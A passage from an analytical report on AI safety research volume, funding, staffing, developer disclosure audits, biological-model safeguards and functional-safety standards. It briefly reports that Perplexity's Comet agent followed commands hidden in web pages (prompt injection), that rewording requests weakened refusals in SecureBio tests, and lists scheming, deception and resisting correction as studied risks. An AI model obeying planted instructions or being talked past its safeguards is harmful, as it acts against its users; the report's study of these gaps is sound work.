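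The two results are compatible. Many of ETO's two million articles apply an existing method to subjects such as crop yields or X-rays, while the conferences accept only 20 to 30% of submissions and favour new work on the models themselves. The conference analysts also used a narrower definition of safety, centred on advanced models and on systems that don't do what people intend, and put fairness, truthfulness and explainability in other categories. ETO's 2% figure only covers work up to 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or just under 1%. That is lower than ETO's share for nearly the same years, as one would expect from the narrower definition.

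Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contains a third count, based on a keyword search of six conferences. The number of papers on responsible AI rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share at the general conferences stayed near 8%.

| Count | Where it looks | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring | About 2% |
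| Conference analysts | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Mainly advanced models and misalignment | 0.3% rising to 8.3% |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2019–2025 | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | Flat, near 8% |

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are among Stanford's six conferences, so counts from overlapping sets of meetings show either a flat trend or a roughly 25-fold rise. Fairness and privacy were already established topics in 2019, whereas work on misaligned language models hardly existed. The keywords may also miss papers that a language model can identify. Stanford found 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, fewer than the 744 safety papers that the other analysts found at three.

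None of these counts shows safety research growing more slowly than AI research as a whole. This is some evidence that safety research is not falling further behind other AI research, but the use of AI may have grown faster than both.

### What the papers study

The conference analysts assigned each safety paper to one topic. The table gives the six largest topics and six of the smaller ones.

| Topic | Papers | What it involves |
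|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Working out what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training a model to behave as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Blocking harmful requests or answers |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising work too difficult for people to check directly |
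| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching a model's behaviour for signs of trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Preventing failures among interacting agents |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Studying models that mislead people |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do |
| Biological risk | 3 | Preventing help with biological weapons or accidents |

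The six largest of the analysts' 17 topics account for 89% of the papers. Most of this work concerns the model rather than the hospital, factory or office where people use it. None of the 17 topics is a field of application, so a paper on how nurses respond to a chatbot's mistakes would not clearly fit any of them.

The small counts may understate the work on a topic. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen might be classed under dangerous-capability evaluations instead of biological risk, and biosecurity researchers often publish elsewhere. The analysts note that much safety work appears only in preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. The count of three papers on biological risk therefore shows that the topic is almost absent from these conferences, which is a weaker claim than an expert judgement that it is neglected. The size of interpretability, the largest topic,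 is also debatable because the line between it and explainability is blurred. Excluding it would lower safety's overall share from 4.2% to 3.0%.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined the difference between studying a model and studying its use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Over time, the companies increasingly studied alignment and pre-release testing, and studied bias less.

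Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. Not all of these papers were about safety. Of the 62 on medicine, about a quarter dealt with safety or reliability, or roughly 16 papers from eleven major institutions in five years. Four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering, although these safeguards are widely used, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

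The search used crude keywords, such as "hospital" or "clinician" for medical papers, so it would have missed a medical paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. The collection also centres on language models and similar systems, so it is a poor guide to work on driverless cars or scan-reading software. Even so, a search with better keywords would have to find several times as many papers to change the conclusion.

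The results partly fit the prediction about commercial motives. Companies wrote 30% of the papers on generative AI, but 46% of those on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors that paying customers notice. They wrote only 13% of those on misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than their customers. Medicine fits less well, because companies wrote 15% of those papers even though doctors and patients are customers. And if commercial motives were the main cause, university researchers should have done much better than 6%. Strauss and colleagues offer another reason that applies to universities: companies keep the records of how people use their products. Researchers who can't see those records can still test a model in the laboratory.

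The literature was less centred on language models before they became popular products. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended on 1 November 2023. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or a blurred image that makes a classifier fail, and the next largest dealt with the lack of monitoring. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes a system resisting correction. Many papers studied how a machine can learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits, a problem close to traditional control engineering.

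Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that presenting it as a project about human extinction drives away people who could contribute. Their review supports the claim about breadth, but it cannot show how much safety work existed in particular applications, because they excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one narrow field. For example, they would have excluded a paper useful only to the designers of one kind of surgical robot.

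### Money

The best public estimate of charitable funding for AI safety comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its entries add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the total expected for 2026.

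Many of these numbers are guesses. The bulletin's estimate of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling half a year's growth in the total on Longview's website. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is listed at $250 million for 2026 after nothing in 2025, and its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is also counted twice, since one funder may give through another. Adding the income of research groups would count more money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists commitments to one safety research organisation from Coefficient Giving and two other funders already in the bulletin.

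These sums are very small compared with the industry's investment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. That is about 750 times the charitable total for 2025 and 400 times the expected total for 2026.

Neither ratio is a good measure of safety. Capital spending covers buildings, chips and power that are also used for search engines, online shops and other companies' software, and some of those chips run safety tests. The charitable total leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. The two sums also need not be close, because checking that something is safe can cost much less than building it.

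Businesses that use AI may spend more on making it safe than all charities combined. In a survey for Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 22% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion budgeted $50 million or more for responsible AI. Eleven budgets of $50 million would match the charitable total for 2025. However, these budgets include lawyers and purchased software, and spending on things like privacy law compliance may not make AI less likely to hurt anyone.

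Growth rates are more useful than the ratio between the totals, because each compares a total with its own earlier value. If the forecasts hold, charitable funding will more than triple in 2026 while the four companies' capital spending rises by 77%. This is evidence against a widening funding gap, but it is fragile, because over 90% of the expected increase in charitable funding comes from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, and a change of plans at any one of them could erase much of that increase.

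### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the technical figure, the author listed 70 organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made a guess for each, described in the post as intuitive.

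The estimate is probably too low. It gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety researchers, but one commenter thought the team had more than 40. Another noticed that the author keeps revising figures for earlier years upwards, and inferred that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low. The author replied that some of the revisions came from a change of method. The new model assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, which inflates the figures for early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

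The conference papers suggest a bigger omission. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated number of technical researchers doubled, but the yearly number of safety papers rose from 48 to 744. The analysts retrieved the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026 and could link only 150 of them to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Most of the growth therefore comes from people not covered by a list of safety organisations, such as university researchers who write one safety paper among several on other subjects.

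The most informative ratio for a company would be safety staff to research staff, or safety computing to all computing. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, attempted something similar and reportedly counted 373 people focused on AI safety, or 3.4% of staff, across four leading companies. The reported numbers differ widely between companies, with roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The tally also leaves "safety" undefined, so it could include an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, a moderator who reviews complaints and a lobbyist who works on safety bills. A small change in who qualifies would affect the count more than a year's hiring.

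### Quality, unpublished work and use

Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a trivial variation. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article, so other researchers do pay attention to this work. But researchers also cite papers to criticise them, and famous laboratories attract citations whatever they publish. The conference analysts considered scoring papers by their relevance to the most serious risks, but gave up because the language model did this poorly and people sometimes disagreed.

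Unpublished work can bias a count in either direction. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke classified 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that he had missed safety posts on a separate Anthropic website. They also objected that the companies often publish safety work but rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications would exceed its share of effort. Counts probably understate research on the safety of deployed products, because a company that studies, for example, how its chatbot affects lonely users has legal and commercial reasons to keep the results private.

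Published safety methods may also go unused. Many businesses build products on a developer's model and may have to add their own safeguards, because those in the developer's chatbot don't always apply to those products. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many of these businesses add safeguards, or how well the safeguards work.

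## What developers publish about the safety of their systems

Several groups now regularly check what AI developers have made public about safety. They list the things a responsible developer might disclose, search each developer's websites, papers and policies for them, and score what they find. Outsiders can't count the safety work a company leaves unpublished.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write "None" when they have confirmed that something does not exist and "None found" when they could find no public information about it. "None found" is hard to interpret, because the developer may have skipped the work, kept the results private, or published them somewhere the researchers did not look.

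When the audits below find no published safety results, that is good evidence of a disclosure gap but weak evidence that developers did no testing, because none of the audits measures how often developers who test also publish. Suppose 60 of 100 developers test their products for safety and half of those publish the results. Auditors will find no results for 70 developers, but 30 of those (43%) will have run tests. If nine-tenths of the testers published, auditors would find no results for 46 developers, and only 6 of those (13%) would have run tests. Published results aren't conclusive either, since Stanford HAI warns that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

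### Benchmark scores

Stanford HAI's claim that safety benchmarks are not keeping up draws on two tables covering seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. One table lists nine capability benchmarks and the other nine responsible-AI benchmarks, such as BBQ, which measures social bias, and StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to harmful requests. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 responsible-AI results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5. xAI's Grok 4.1 had no entry in either table.

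Stanford HAI cautions that the empty cells in the tables do not necessarily mean developers are ignoring safety. Developers run internal evaluations and attack their own models to find weaknesses, but they rarely report results on benchmarks that their competitors also use. The tables therefore show only how little of this testing outsiders can compare.

Outsiders can also run some of these benchmarks. HELM Safety, a Stanford project, tests models from the major developers on BBQ and several other benchmarks, and most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Because these scores are so close together, buyers would learn little from seeing them in a developer's own report. They would probably learn more from seeing how models perform under deliberate attack. On another benchmark, AILuminate, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use,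 but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards.

### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about general-purpose models, also called foundation models. Companies earn points for disclosing the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

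Changes in method explain part of that movement. In 2024 the companies began submitting their own reports, which included information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit a report that year, so the researchers gathered their information themselves.

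New entrants can't explain the whole decline, because six companies that had been scored before also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. The stricter or different indicators could explain some of those losses. But at least one company, AI21 Labs, clearly cut back, disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Most of the index is not about safety, and a company could gain many points by describing its training data. Scores were also low on the parts closest to safety, where companies earned an average of 32% of the points for disclosing risks and 37% for disclosing how they reduce them. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points for risks, while IBM earned all of them. The average for capabilities was only 40%, so the gap between disclosure of capabilities and of risks is much smaller here than in Stanford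 HAI's benchmark tables. A likely explanation is that developers publish information about risks, but in forms that are hard to compare.

EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, criticised the first edition of the index for giving too much weight to things that companies can fix on paper without changing what they do. It also accused the researchers of factual errors and of bias against open models like its own. Some of those complaints concern indicators that no longer exist, but the one about paperwork still applies. Wan and colleagues themselves find that companies score considerably higher when they write their own reports and spend more time discussing their disclosures with the researchers.

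### Agents

Developers publish less about the safety of agents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, and recorded 45 facts about each. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) on safety, evaluation and social impact, compared with 8% of the other 1,110 entries, which covered subjects such as price and technical design. Different researchers handled different categories of facts, so some of the difference may arise because some searched more thoroughly than others, although at least one other researcher reviewed each entry.

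Developers published internal safety results for only five of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues could document outside testing for three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers reported capability results for only nine agents.

These counts leave out safety tests of the underlying model. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish such tests, so an agent with a blank entry may use a well-tested model. But those tests provide little evidence about what happens once someone connects the model to tools that can send money or delete files.

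Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, carries out a user's task without stopping for approval. In 2025 security researchers found that it could follow commands hidden in a web page as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, hired an outside firm to try to break into its agent product but published neither the methods nor the results.

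Business customers can demand evidence before they sign a contract, which might push developers to publish more about safety, but the two indexes differ on this. In the transparency index, the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Among agents, however, products for businesses had the most blanks on safety, at 66%, against 44% for chat products. Their makers more often publish certificates for data security and legal compliance, which probably cover what a corporate buyer's lawyers ask about but do not show how often an agent does something harmful.

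Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so most developers did not use the chance to supply missing information. The index excludes agents made for a single field, such as those that run laboratory equipment, so its results may not apply to them.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, from benchmark results to protection for whistleblowers, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six areas, then averaged those six results to get each company's overall grade.

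| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Over half a year, four companies' grades fell and one rose. This is some evidence of decline, though the institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

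The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI answered for the previous edition but not for this one, and its grade dropped to an F. Companies with more safety work to report are probably more willing to answer, but not answering may also lower a grade directly. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

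The grades for current harms depend less on what companies choose to disclose, because they include benchmark results from outside groups. xAI and Mistral also received an F in this category, so their low grades are probably not due only to missing disclosures. Alibaba and Z.ai received a C- for current harms but an F for risk assessment, which suggests that missing documents lowered their grades more.

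The grades are also hard to check, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Endorsing a policy is not a safety practice, but with equal weights those two indicators would make up only about 3% of the overall grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

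The index is more convincing where it compares a company's documents with its earlier ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and all four have since weakened or dropped them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement. Critics could notice the retreat only because the pledges were public, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to publish less.

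### Biology and medicine

Some biological AI models design proteins or predict how a virus will behave, and a few could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of over 360 biological AI models had any safeguard against misuse. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 models released since September 2024. The two counts selected models differently, so the similar percentages don't show that the share of models with safeguards stayed the same.

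The larger count also includes leading language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Only about 17 of the nearly 1,200 other models (1.4%) had them. Of all the models, only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release.

These percentages probably exaggerate the danger, because many of the models are used for ordinary work, such as finding small molecules that might become drugs, and may need no safeguards. The share of hazardous models that have safeguards would be a better measure, but neither count provides it. Villalobos and Atanasov note that the most capable models tend to have more protection.

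The method may also miss safeguards. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from papers, and its staff then checked every entry that reported a safeguard. This check removes false reports of safeguards, but it can't find safeguards that the model missed or that the paper didn't mention. Epoch AI also leaves the safeguard entries out of its public database and shares them on request, because details of protective measures could help someone defeat them.

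The safeguards that do exist may not work well. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left certain viruses out of its training data, but anyone who downloads a model can train it further on the missing data and may recover the lost ability. Many biological models have an application gap, because their developers could at least assess the risks before release. Protecting a freely downloadable model is partly a research gap.

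The FDA reviews AI medical devices before it authorises them, so a manufacturer that publishes little has still shown evidence to the agency. But unpublished evidence doesn't help a hospital choose between two scan-reading programs. Products that need no FDA review, such as Epic's sepsis tool, can reach hospitals without any outsider checking the evidence.

### Outside tests and legal duties

The leading developers of language models disclose more than the averages suggest. According to Epoch AI, their standard practice before releasing a model includes assessing its risks and testing it for dangerous biological abilities. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, and Claude Code had public information for all eight safety entries.

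Some outside testers now publish their own findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed pre-release versions of OpenAI models and reported that the models consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give detailed practical help. It also reported that rewording a request could weaken the refusals, and that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around them. Disclosing that gap in testing is valuable because readers can see which question is still open. They could not learn this from a system card that mentions only "external testing".

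Even full publication would not settle how dangerous these models are. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed developers' published tests and concluded that they "only tell us a limited amount" about whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It still judged that Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter precautions, because the tests could not rule out the danger. Better evidence would probably require experiments in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

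Legal requirements are beginning to replace voluntary disclosure and are in force or on the way in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Life Institute reports that as the deadlines for compliance approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller accounts of how they manage severe risks. Some of these documents still lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

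## Engineering standards and laws for AI in safety-critical systems

Makers of railway signals and aircraft controls have worked with measurable thresholds and independent audits for decades. Their products are safety-critical, meaning a failure can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. The engineering practice behind them, called functional safety, makes sure that protective controls work when needed.

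### How functional safety works

Suppose a driverless truck follows a fenced track through a freight yard. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, a list of what could go wrong, which includes a worker opening the gate and stepping in front of the truck. They then decide how reliable the protection has to be. If someone does this once a year, and the yard's operator and regulator will tolerate at most one collision in 5,000 years, the emergency stop may fail no more than once in 5,000 emergencies.

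The international standard IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the targets for protection that acts only in an emergency. The standard sets separate hourly targets for controls that work continuously, such as steering.

| Level | Chance of failure per emergency | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
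|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The truck's emergency stop needs SIL 3. If its steering also needs SIL 3, the steering may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years.

Test driving cannot practically prove that a truck has fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years for one truck running continuously. For hardware, engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts, and they take credit for inspections and self-checks that find faults early. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, so the standard controls how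 people specify, write and check software.

The team therefore writes precise requirements, such as "when the gate opens, the controller applies the brakes within half a second". Engineers can trace each requirement back to a hazard and forward to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. They confirm that they built what the requirements describe (verification) and that the result protects people in the yard (validation). The team collects the evidence in a safety case and keeps monitoring the truck in service.

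These methods have worked very well. At the 2022 level of risk, for example, a person could fly on a commercial jet every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident, according to the US National Academies' expert committee study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

### Why a learned component breaks the chain

Now suppose the yard takes down the fence and gives the truck cameras and a neural network that has to recognise pedestrians. The network is a model whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training.

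Nobody can write a requirement that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, because a pedestrian may be crouching behind a bin or carrying a mattress. Developers supply labelled pictures instead, and these become the specification, as the National Academies committee points out. No one can photograph every combination of person, posture and weather, so the specification is always incomplete, and some of the labels are wrong. Because there is no written definition, testers have to check the network's answers against more labelled pictures.

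Engineers also lose traceability. If the network misses someone, they can't trace the error to a faulty line of code or find out what the network failed to learn by inspecting the numbers inside it. The network can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on background snow to identify bears.

Performance also changes when the data change, even if the software stays the same. Training favours common cases, since these contribute most to the average score. If the network misses 1% of standing people and 20% of crouching people, it misses about 1.2% overall in a yard where 1% of people crouch. When the truck moves to a yard where mechanics work on the ground and 10% of people crouch, the network misses 2.9%. The committee reports that the same problem is common in medicine, when a hospital with many rural patients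 or military veterans adopts a scan-reading system trained at a university hospital.

The required failure rates make all this much harder to fix. The National Academies committee compares an accuracy of 97% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with a common target for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. These error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, so a network with a thousandth of the errors would still make 30,000 times too many. The comparison is loose, because the 97% comes from a 2019 paper and is measured per picture, whereas standards usually set failure rates per hour or per emergency. A truck's camera also photographs the same pedestrian many times, but the repeated pictures add limited protection because whatever hides a person in one frame often hides them in the next.

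### Monitors and fallbacks

The usual remedy is to treat the network as unreliable and build a safe system around it, which *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, recommends for every learned model. In the truck, a laser scanner could measure the distance to the nearest object of any kind, and a short program could apply the brakes whenever that distance is shorter than the truck's stopping distance. The scanner and program form a monitor, and stopping is the fallback. Engineers can specify and verify both in the conventional way, because neither requires a definition of a pedestrian.

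If the network misses one hazard in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 10,000, and the two fail independently, both will miss only one in 10 million. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If thick fog blinds both the camera and the laser in one hazard out of 100,000, the pair will fail at least 100 times as often as calculated.

A monitor also needs a check that is much simpler than the task itself. The truck's monitor can check distance, but no short program can tell whether a diagnosis is right. The fallback also has to be safe, and stopping is safe for a truck but impossible for an aircraft in flight. If a monitor is so cautious that it brakes for every cloud of steam, the yard's staff have a reason to switch it off.

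Some designers use machine learning in the monitor too, which brings back the original problem. For example, a car that is allowed to drive itself only in good weather might use a camera to look for fog, and the National Academies committee warns that errors in this check could threaten safety. Detecting unfamiliar objects has a similar weakness, because a network learns only the features its training required. If every vehicle in the training pictures had wheels, the network may never have learned to represent wheels, and could classify a vehicle on tracks as an ordinary truck.

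In medicine, the fallback is often a doctor who reads the AI's advice and remains responsible for the patient. The committee considers this inconsistent with practice in many safety-critical fields, where the maker must show before deployment that a system is safe without relying on a person to step in.

### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies published the study in October 2025, although its evidence stops at the end of 2024. It covers physical systems, such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, but not chatbots. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for it and has an interest in the subject, but readers can check the technical arguments.

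The committee's most important finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and hardly talk to each other. Machine learning researchers usually try to raise average accuracy across many settings, while safety engineers try to rule out particular failures in one well-defined setting. The committee concludes that current machine learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, and it calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

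Its research agenda lists ten gaps. They correspond closely to the broken links in the truck example:

| What engineers lack | Research the committee wants |
|---|---|
| A specification | Tools for stating what training data must contain; public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and rate the harm in each |
| Stable behaviour | Learning methods that cope with changed conditions; ways to prevent or detect reliance on misleading clues such as snow |
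| Traceability | Explanations of a model's outputs that don't take enormous amounts of labour |
| A known error rate | General ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions, and to check that the stated uncertainty is right |
| Verification | Mathematical checks that work on large networks; tests and measures for whole systems in use |

Existing methods solve small versions of these problems. One technique lists possible labels for a photograph and guarantees that the correct label is on the list 99% of the time. But a self-driving car has to predict the paths of all the cyclists, cars and pedestrians around it, and the committee knows of no general way to express the uncertainty in such a prediction. Even for simple labels, a 1% error rate is far too high for SIL 3.

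Verification has the same problem of scale. Researchers hold competitions for software that proves properties of neural networks, for example that no slight change to an image can alter the network's answer. The committee judges these tools to be "orders of magnitude behind" the networks that engineers use for perception, partly because researchers test the tools on small data sets. It believes that scaling them up to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models is infeasible.

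This is good evidence of a research gap but weaker evidence of a lag, because the study does not measure whether the gap was smaller five years earlier. Researchers had also begun work on the gap before the study came out, through a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning-enabled systems. In February 2025, researchers from the programme met others in the field and drew up their own research agenda, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). They note that safety is less well defined for chatbots and treatment advice than for robots, so the agenda for physical systems may be easier to carry out.

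It is less clear whether companies are waiting for this research. The National Academies committee writes that machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and that developers have already put systems into public use without ensuring their safety. It gives no count of such systems with that claim. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, argues that machine learning is difficult to fit into safety-critical work and that this has sharply limited its economic effect, which implies that many organisations are holding back.

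Both could be right, because regulators intervene at different times. According to the National Academies, the US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator more often does so near the end. When there is no method for proving a product safe, a requirement for prior approval keeps it off the market, but without that requirement the product can remain in use unproven.

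### How long standards have taken

Standards could close part of this gap by defining what evidence a maker must produce. Several bodies have written such standards, some much faster than others.

| Field | Document | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | UL 4600 | Draft in 2019, first edition in April 2020, third edition in 2023 |
| AI in road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 |
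| Functional safety and AI | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in early 2024 |
| Functional safety and AI | ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Working group formed in late 2023; still a draft when the National Academies reviewed it |
| Aviation | Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Draft in April 2021, first issue in December 2021, second in March 2024, proposal for formal rules in November 2025 |
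| Medical devices | FDA guidance on change-control plans | Proposal in April 2019, draft in April 2023, final version in December 2024 |
| Industrial control | Joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries | Published in December 2025 |

UL 4600 was developed quickly, partly because it does not prescribe a technique or a passing score. To meet it, the maker of a driverless vehicle must provide a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. This approach suits a changing technology, but its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the reviewer can spot a weak argument.

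ISO/PAS 8800 builds on older car standards, including ISO 21448, which covers cars that work as designed but meet a situation they cannot handle. Neural networks usually fail in this way. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", requires less agreement among countries than a full standard, so ISO can publish it faster.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes the problems of using AI for functional safety without setting requirements. Its successor is supposed to set them, and the National Academies committee expects that document to be the foundation for later standards in cars, machinery and industrial processes. Until then, engineers must use standards written for conventional software. The international committee responsible for AI standards has acknowledged that many of these do not directly address machine learning, and the National Academies note that some standards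 forbid certain uses of it.

EASA's first guidance on AI in aviation covered systems that assist people, and the second issue extended it to systems that work in a team with them. In the United States, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) sets out proposals from NASA for certifying AI in aviation.

The FDA's change-control plans let a manufacturer retrain a device's model without applying again for each change. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can make them once the FDA has authorised the plan. The final guidance came five years and eight months after the proposal, and ChatGPT was released in between. The process took that long partly because Congress did not write such plans into law until December 2022.

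The industrial guidance of December 2025 advises operators of equipment such as pumps, turbines and power lines to keep people in charge of important decisions and to make sure the plant can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. This advice is ordinary functional safety, and it isn't binding.

Most of these documents were written for narrow systems, which change more slowly than chatbots. A standard that takes five years to write may still be useful for a scan reader or a braking system, but it is much less likely to cover what happens when someone adds a language model to the control room. The National Academies committee thinks that existing processes may be adequate for some kinds of machine learning but not for generative AI.

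### New laws and their dates

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, was the most ambitious attempt to write binding rules for AI across all industries. Its duties for "high-risk" systems include risk management and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. It did so partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

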